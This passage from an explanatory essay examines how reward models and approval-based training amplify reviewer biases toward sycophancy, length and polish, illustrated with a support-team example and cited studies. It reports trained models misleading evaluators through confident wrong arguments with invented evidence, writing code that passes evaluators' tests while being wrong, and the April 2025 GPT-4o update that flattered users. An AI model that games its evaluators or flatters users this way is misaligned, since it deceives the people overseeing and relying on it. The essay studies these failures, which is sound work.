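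The trained model's mistakes were harder to spot. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong one and backed it with more convincing invented evidence. In one programming case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Its code was also more tangled, so the evaluator couldn't easily find the fault by reading it.

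In a separate run, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more correct, and false approvals rose much less than before. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the earlier increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog track. They had planned to build on the work, but noticed that their re-trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the reading questions.

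The cause seemed to be missing text. The training code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens down to a few hundred. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward little besides a convincing argument.

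Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then re-ran the reading task with the reward model trained on general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tried the new set-up with the passages shortened and hidden again. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. In the original, accuracy fell as the reward rose, but here it didn't. This doesn't fit well with the critics' claim that the missing text entirely explains the original effect. The choice of model or the way it answered must have mattered too.

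Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check a long article against every argument, and that the judges in an earlier study on debate hadn't seen the full text either. They added that widely used training software often cuts off long inputs, and that organisations without a leading laboratory's computing budget may well do the same. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate study had other help in judging whether an argument was correct, and that the original paper never mentioned these limits. The second point is serious because the paper presented its set-up as standard practice.

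The human results still hold. People approved far more of the trained models' wrong answers, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but most of the problems were complete. The study no longer supports the claim that ordinary, well-run training has this effect. However, the critics accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

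The missing stories matter more for the support team than they might for a large laboratory. The purchase date that decides a refund is in the billing system. If the engineer trains a reward model on questions and drafts alone, it can't check whether "you're fully covered" is true, just as the reward models in the experiment couldn't check arguments against the passage. If the drafting model doesn't have the date either, the set-up is almost the same as the one the critics called unrealistic.

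### Letting a model do the checking

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can run tests on everything it sees. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how many errors such reviewers miss. They took 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All of them had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each one approved:

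| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

These rates are for errors that had already passed one set of tests, so the rates for ordinary mistakes would probably be lower. Raising Opus's effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong patches and cost about five cents more per review. At low effort, Opus gave its verdict without reasoning first in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved all 18 patches, and six of them were wrong.

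A false approval rate is hard to interpret without the approval rate for correct outputs. Opus at medium effort has almost the same false approval rate as the support team in the January example, 47% against 50%, but its verdicts are much more useful because it approved 33 of the 35 correct patches. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, 83.3% of incoming patches are correct, compared with 90.9% of the patches Opus approves. For the support team, the share of correct drafts rises only from 82% before review to 84% among approved drafts, because the team approves little more than half of its correct drafts.

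The study's main weakness is its labels. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the approvals counted as mistakes may have been correct. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically significant for any of the three models. Shen and colleagues also have a stake in the subject, since two of them work for a company that makes a tool with this kind of review step.

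### A dispute over users' complaints

Besides asking for verdicts, a company can look for feedback in users' next messages, such as "that's wrong" or "great, thanks". Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from this feedback.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. In longer conversations, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The praise was sometimes misleading, because many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and users encouraged the chatbot when it complied. In WildChat, however, praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests that the model had handled well.

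The researchers then tested whether complaints help a model write a better answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, once with the user's complaint about an earlier answer and once from scratch. A reward model rated the answer informed by the complaint higher in only 48% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't.

Training on these answers gave mixed results. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, after training on answers informed by WildChat complaints. It scored 6.38 after training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same requests from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the model did worse with the complaint-informed answers, scoring 23.4 compared with 28.0 with the fresh ones. It scored 26.0 before training on either set. Liu and colleagues conclude that this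 feedback is noisy as a training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend blame the judges instead in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). In their experiment, they planted four types of error in good answers to 500 difficult requests, so that they knew what needed fixing. One type removed a crucial detail. For example, a database command that should delete inactive users lost its condition and would delete every user. Other models then revised the answers, either with simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error or with no feedback.

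With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved by more than 30 percentage points, to roughly 80%. Even telling Gemini only that something was wrong raised its rate to 89.7%. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These last figures are less reliable because a model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with people's.

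The researchers then looked at the 205 planted errors that Gemini had fixed only when it had feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model acting as judge, compared each corrected answer with the one that still contained the error. It picked the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. In similar cases from real conversations, it picked the answer that had resolved the complaint 34% of the time.

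When two answers differed only in the planted error, the judge chose the one without it between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. Even if all its failures had been on the 205 difficult errors, it would still have been right on at least three quarters of those. Much of the drop to 54.6% must therefore come from the other differences between the two revisions. Without feedback, Gemini made more changes to style and fewer to substance, and the judge seems to have rewarded the changes to style.

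Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models are worse at judging corrections to errors they can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix alone, and 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback.

This casts doubt on the 48% and 19% in the earlier study, because a reward model made those comparisons and may have had the same weakness. It doesn't settle whether companies should train on complaints, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers without training any model. The finding about misplaced praise still holds. Both studies indicate that a complaint can contain useful information, which a bare approval usually doesn't. If the support team's engineer uses an automated judge to decide whether reviewers' rewrites have improved the model, the judge may miss the corrections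 the model most needed from a person.

### Predicting verdicts without reading the answer

A content-blind probe is an easy way to measure how well surface patterns predict a set of verdicts. It is a very simple model that uses only features such as an answer's length, not the answer itself. The engineer trains it on some of the verdicts and tests it on the rest. If it predicts the test verdicts about as well as a large judge that reads everything, the large judge's score isn't evidence that it checks content.

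*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of this kind on EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The audit covered 1,625 pairs, excluding ties. Its probe used 18 numbers for each pair. Four were based on the lengths of the descriptions, and 14 recorded which of seven AI systems had written each one. The probe multiplied each number by a learned weight, added up the results and turned the total into a probability with the function σ.

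The researchers scored predictions with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines two kinds of error for each possible verdict. The probe scored 65.8. A judge with seven billion parameters, trained on the same verdicts and given the text, video and audio, scored 66.8. The margins of error overlap, so the larger model had no clear advantage.

Most of the probe's success came from the identity of each description's writer. The probe scored 65.5 with the writer's identity alone and 56.1 with length alone. When the researchers shuffled the identities, the score fell to 47.3. The probe got the identities from the dataset's records, but a judge can work them out from the writing. A basic classifier that counted words and two-word phrases identified the system that wrote the description 99.5% of the time.

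The trained judges apparently learned to use this information to favor the system people usually preferred. In 552 pairs, people had preferred the description from the system that usually lost, but the trained judges still chose the usual winner's between 59% and 80% of the time.

A high score for the probe shows that a judge could do just as well without checking the answers, but the reviewers may still have checked them. One system may win most of the time because its descriptions are more accurate, in which case knowing which system wrote a description is a useful clue to its quality. Yang and colleagues likewise say their results don't mean that people's preferences are inherently about style.

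A low score doesn't prove careful reviewing either, because the probe can detect only the patterns that someone thought to include. The support team also couldn't use the most informative clue in the audit, because a single model writes all of the team's drafts each month, so its probe would have to use features such as length, greetings, numbered lists and exclamation marks.

Suppose that probe predicts approvals almost as well as the team's reward model does. Most of its accuracy might come from numbered lists, but perhaps the model writes a list mainly when it has found the right menu page, so reviewers who approve lists are usually approving correct answers. An audit can test this by looking only at drafts known to be wrong. If reviewers approve 60% of the wrong drafts that have a list and 35% of the wrong drafts that don't, correctness can't explain the difference. Either the lists or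 something that tends to come with them is leading reviewers to approve wrong answers.

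## How one round of training enlarges a small bias

When reviewers prefer drafts with numbered lists, training on their verdicts passes that preference on to next month's drafts. The preference can grow in two places. A reward model may give lists more weight than the reviewers did, and the drafting model, trained to get higher scores, then writes more lists. Imitation and DPO don't use a reward model, so with these methods the bias can grow only in the drafting model.

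### From a tendency to a rule

A reward model usually treats the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B as σ(A's score − B's score). Suppose reviewers pick the answer with a list in 65.5% of comparisons. The reward model can match this by adding 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655.

The reward model in this example accurately records a mild preference for lists. But when two answers differ only in the list, the one with the list always gets the higher score, so reinforcement learning always favours it, even though reviewers chose it only about two times in three. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help, because the reward model is already accurate.

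Real reward models do make mistakes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured them for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they built 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

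Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Let H be 1 if the majority preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 if it didn't, and let M be the same for the reward model. The two measures are

skew = average of M

miscalibration = average of |M − H|

Skew is how often the reward model rates the answer with the feature higher, and miscalibration is how often its ratings disagree with people's. Both measures are needed. If people and the reward model each rated the longer answer higher in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews would match even though their ratings disagreed on every pair.

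The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences. On average, their scores went against the majority's preference on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, when little else differed, people slightly disliked the version with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with winning the comparison), while a reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36).

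To find the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons on which the reward models had trained. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The researchers conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into stronger preferences.

That conclusion fits some of the features better than others. The reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of the test pairs, far above 65.5%, but the people who judged those pairs picked it about as often. Perhaps people prefer lists when nothing else distinguishes two answers. For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is lower than the 54.4% in the training data. More likely, answers with jargon had other merits, such as more detail, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.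 When the test pairs separated jargon from those merits, people mostly stopped choosing it, but the reward models did not.

On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges favoured it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A support team that replaced its reward model with a chatbot judge might therefore remove one bias and introduce another.

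### Why length comes first

A reward model improves fastest in training by learning easily detected features that predict many verdicts. Length is one such feature, since the longer answer often wins. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *WorldPM* while training reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as the verdicts.

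They split held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the reward model correctly predicted 82% of the verdicts when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. As the model saw more data, its accuracy stayed about the same on the pairs won by longer answers and rose slowly on the others. To predict when a shorter answer would win, it had to learn something about the answers besides their length.

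The model's choices were still more closely tied to length than the voters' were, though the gap narrowed with more data and larger models. Formatting such as headings and bold text had a weaker effect than length. These results are encouraging for a company with millions of verdicts. But each training step in this experiment used 10,000 pairs, and the support team, at 500 rewrites a month, would need 20 months to collect enough for one step. The comparison is rough, because a small team would train in much smaller steps and learn more from each pair, but its reward model probably won't get far past the stage where length matters most.

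Careful reviewing seems to give the reward model less of a style preference to learn. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested how much a separate adjustment for style improved their predictions of verdicts. It made little difference for verdicts from trained annotators who followed guidelines and had their work checked, but a substantial difference for verdicts from the general public and from GPT-4.

### Repairing the reward model with counter-examples

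Bharadwaj's team also tried to remove the biases by adding 500 to 1,000 training examples for each feature. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for miscalibration.

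| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For length, the repaired models' skew moved towards people's while their miscalibration hardly changed, so they either chose the longer answer about as often as before on the pairs where people disagreed with them, or offset the corrections with new errors.

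The design of the examples probably explains part of this. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature when it was meant to ignore it. That helps if the model already overvalued the feature. But the reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, and training overcorrected for both.

Other work suggests that such biases are hard to remove one at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with new ones towards the style of particular models and the order of the answers. They could reduce the simpler biases without making the scores worse overall, but the same method did not work well on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single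 bias redirects the pressure of training onto others. It also cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing the link between length and reward more than doubled the errors on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

### One round by hand

Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 drafts are polished but wrong, and reviewers approve 60% of them, or 120. The other 800 are plain and right, and reviewers approve 50% of them, or 400. The engineer then trains the model to imitate the 520 approved drafts, 120 of which are wrong. If the new model reproduces that mix, its share of wrong drafts rises from 20% to 23.1%.

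The approval rate rises too, but only from 52.0% to 52.3%. A team that reviews 2,000 drafts a month would get 62 more wrong drafts and six more approvals. The number of approvals would vary by 20 or so from month to month by chance alone, so nobody watching it would notice the increase.

Before training, there was one wrong draft for every four right ones, a ratio of 0.25. Training multiplied this ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, raising it to 0.30, and the next round can multiply it again.

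Reinforcement learning can enlarge the bias much more from the same verdicts. A reward model that scores drafts by their log-odds of approval gives the polished, wrong ones a score of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the plain, right ones log(0.5/0.5) = 0. In the ideal case, training multiplies the ratio of wrong to right drafts by exp(0.405/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. Training harder means using a smaller β, which makes this factor larger.

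| Training | Polished and wrong | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| Imitating approved drafts | 23.1% | 52.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 27.3% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.25 | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 93.5% | 59.4% |

In the last row, the approval rate has gone up by about seven points and almost every draft is wrong. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum, and real drafts don't come in just two kinds. Still, the example shows that the size of the reviewers' bias doesn't determine how much damage it does, since the reviewers behave identically in every row. There is some evidence of the same effect with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

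### The general formula

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this calculation. They study models that agree with a user's false belief, but the formula applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let g be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for an answer without it. Let w be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For ideal reinforcement learning, w = exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Then

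change in the feature's share = Cov(g, w) / average of w

The covariance and the average are both over the old model's answers to a given question. Cov(g, w) is positive if answers with the feature have a higher w on average than answers without it, and negative if they have a lower one. So a feature becomes more common whenever it goes along with high reward among the answers the model already writes, even if it isn't the reason for the high reward.

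If p is the feature's share before training, w₁ the average w of answers with the feature, and w₀ the average w of answers without it, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

When a model is trained to imitate approved drafts, the approval rates replace w. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.52 = 0.031, the same 3.1 percentage points as before.

The term p(1 − p) means that a model that nearly always gives the same answer shifts very little. Suppose the support model gives the wrong deletion period in only 1% of its drafts on the subject. With the same approval rates, one round of imitation raises this to 1.2%. The risk is greatest on questions where the model's answers vary, because the reviewers' taste then decides between them. The term is just as small if the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. Approvals can only select from what the model already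 writes, so they can't teach it a correct answer that it never produces.

Shapira and colleagues write that a model's confidence "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". This is true of gentle training, but in the idealised example, reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would raise that 1% to about 37%.

### When the majority verdict misleads

Shapira and colleagues show that training doesn't always make agreement with users more common, even if reviewers usually prefer it, because a reward model's scores also depend on how decisively answers win or lose. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, and that the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. However, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average than corrections, and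 very gentle training makes agreement a little rarer.

Harder training reverses the result. The factor exp(r/β) gives the most weight to the highest scores, which in this example belong to the nine good-looking agreeing answers. With β = 1, their average factor is already 1.35 times that of the corrections, so agreement becomes more common. An engineer who saw sycophancy fall after a light round of training could wrongly expect a full round to reduce it too.

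Shapira's team also conjectures that sycophancy will be greater when people rate answers to their own questions than when someone else rates them. A person who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it simply because it sounds right to them. If they are right, the support team has an advantage over a chatbot company that trains on its users' ratings, because the support team's reviewers are not the customers asking for refunds.

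### Tests with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with known answers and prompts in which the user was mistaken. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

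The reward models gave corrections the higher average reward on most questions, but they gave agreement with the user's mistake the higher average on roughly 30% to 40%. Training on these scores would push a model towards the mistake on those questions.

The researchers next tested whether these averages predict how a different model's answers change when they are selected for high reward. They had the model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They also compared two public versions of that model, and the one trained further with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic.

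The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. It still provides evidence that a bias measured on answers written on instruction carries over to answers that a different model writes without such instructions. A more serious weakness is that the reward models may have scored tone, since answers written to support the user probably sound warmer and more confident. Shapira's team acknowledges this and didn't control for length or sentiment. Whether the bias favors tone or agreement with the user hardly matters to the support team, because a friendly tone that comes with wrong answers is just as harmful, but it does affect which remedy would work.

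Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

λ = β × log(w₁ / w₀)

or zero if w₁ is no larger than w₀. In the example with two kinds of draft, λ comes to 0.405, exactly the gap between the scores, and the share of wrong drafts stays at 20%. The penalty stops training from making things worse but doesn't correct errors that the model was already making.

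Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting this condition stays closer to the result of ordinary training. They haven't trained a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier research in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. The software would need to detect agreement reliably and identify which users are mistaken. For refunds and deletion periods, that requires the same check against the policy that the reviewers were skipping.

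The theory simplifies heavily by assuming unlimited verdicts, a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training departs from these assumptions, and the resulting errors could strengthen or weaken the effect. The formulas are therefore better for working out which way a bias will push and which questions are exposed to it than for forecasting future error rates.

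### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a working product is the April update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had updated the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, five times since May 2024. For each update, engineers typically test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model remembered earlier conversations and how recent its data was.

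Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A small change in how rewards are weighted may be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and training pushes toward flattery even though the users' ratings are no more biased than before.

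The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

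The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well in these tests.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model at length told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' doubts and its users' positive response, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

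The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Complaints followed immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a more serious problem than unearned praise. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the effects, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

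Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding. Going back one round undoes only that round's changes, and an organisation that has drifted for several rounds may not have an older version it is still willing to use.

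The case is strong evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model more sycophantic, and that tests based on approval can miss it. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't describe a version trained without the ratings. In its internal inquiry, however, OpenAI did blame the weight given to conversations that users had liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

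In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and publish the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes some of the follow-up. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, an approach similar to Shapira's penalty. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. If the test and the training scored answers in similar ways, part of that fall may reflect training on the measure itself. Early A/B tests provide more convincing evidence. In random samples of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less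 common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

The pressure to reward what users like continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and several other subjects, including user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

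## What happens when the rounds repeat

Each new round gives the reviewers another chance to catch a bad habit that the last round taught the model, and further training corrects the habit if they do. If they miss it, the model trains on the habit again, and the next round's drafts contain more of it.

### Four rounds with a judge that can't be wrong

The best evidence that repetition helps comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They simulated four rounds with a large model in place of the reviewers. Each round had four steps:

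1. The current drafting model, which had 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A judge with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), learned to predict the judge's choices.
4. The drafting model trained for 6,000 steps to get higher scores from the reward model.

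The researchers treated the judge's scores as the true quality of the answers, so they could see when the reward model's scores stopped tracking that quality. They ran almost every set-up eight times with different random seeds.

Overoptimisation was severe in the first round. Once the drafting model had moved far enough from its starting point, the judge's scores for its answers fell below zero. By the fourth round, the judge's scores stayed positive over the same range, and the reward model's scores were much closer to them. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

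Repeating the rounds helps here because the judge sees the answers that the reward model overrated. In the first round, the reward model has learned only from the original model's answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the drafting model towards unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. In the next round, the judge compares answers of that kind, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

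Reward models trained on every round's comparisons did much better than those trained only on the latest round's. Models trained on a sample from all the rounds, no bigger than one round's data, did only slightly better than those trained on the latest round alone. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than having some from every round.

These results come from runs in which the drafting model restarted from its original version each round. When Wolf's team continued from the latest version instead, as the support team does, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the judge didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, whereas runs that sampled verdicts the same way but restarted from the original version improved every round. Starting from a blend of older and newer versions worked better on average but didn't fix the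 worst runs. The researchers attributed the failure to lost variety, because after so much training the model wrote too few different answers for the reward to distinguish between them.

Wolf and colleagues show that repetition can repair the reward model's errors. Their experiment couldn't test whether it also repairs reviewers' errors, because the judge's choices were correct by definition. Each round could reveal where the reward model disagreed with the judge, but not where the judge was wrong. If the judge had liked friendly answers with the wrong deletion period, four rounds would have produced a reward model that rewarded them more reliably.

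### Good verdicts, bad results

Even correct verdicts don't guarantee that the loop improves. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed, although the answers that the drafting model writes now will be part of the reward model's next training set. A drafting model that took this into account would maximise

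r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's present score, I is how training on this answer would shift the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction of shift that raises the reward model's scores for the drafting model's answers in general. If the reward model overrates an answer, training on a correct verdict will lower its score next time, so the second term is typically negative and the answer is worth less than its present score. Ordinary training leaves this term out, so it keeps pushing the drafting model toward overrated answers.

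In a small simulation where the true quality was known, the ordinary method moved towards the best output and then drifted away from it, while a method that included the term reached it. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model helped substantially. The reward model learned from only the latest 50 samples, which may partly explain why the result looks so different from Wolf's, whose best runs kept every verdict.

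Gauthier and colleagues also tried the idea on a language model with a billion parameters. A version that estimated the missing term from changes in the reward model beat ordinary training on 242 test questions and lost on 201, with 374 ties. That's a slight advantage. Even so, a team can waste good verdicts if its reward model is too small.

### Ten rounds with the same reviewers

The support team's reviewers do make mistakes. In the earlier example, 20% of drafts were wrong, and reviewers approved 60% of these but only 50% of the correct ones, so one round of imitation multiplied the ratio of wrong to right drafts by 1.2. If the approval rates never change, the ratio after t rounds is

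0.25 × 1.2ᵗ

After five rounds the ratio is 0.62, which means 38% of drafts are wrong. Wrong drafts become the majority in the eighth round, and after ten rounds the ratio is 1.55, which means 61% are wrong. The overall approval rate rises from 52.0% to 56.1%, so a team that watched only approvals would think it had made slow progress for ten months.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of this. In their set-up, people see several outputs from a model and pick one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to exp(r), where r is how much people like it. If they choose from a large number of outputs, one round changes the probability of output x to

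pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

After t rounds, the factors have multiplied to exp(t × r(x)). Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies probabilities by exp(r(x)/β), so t rounds of plain imitation have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t, and this effect grows stronger as t increases. With the reward model's scores from the earlier example, ten rounds of imitation change the support team's mix of drafts as much as one round of reinforcement learning with β at about 0.22.

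Several things would probably stop the drift before the tenth round. The approval rates would probably change, because errors become easier to find as they become more common. Customers who have lost their invoices also write back.

Suppose that after ten rounds the reviewers start checking properly, and approve only 20% of the wrong drafts but still 50% of the right ones. Each round now multiplies the ratio of wrong to right drafts by 0.4, and after two rounds the share of wrong drafts is back to 20%. This drift can be reversed quickly, as long as someone notices it and the model still writes some correct drafts.

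Most teams train on more than approvals. The next table shows what happens if part of each month's training set consists of answers that someone has checked and found correct.

| Share of wrong drafts after | Approvals only | 10% checked answers | 20% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| 5 rounds | 38% | 24% | 14% |
| 10 rounds | 61% | 27% | 10% |

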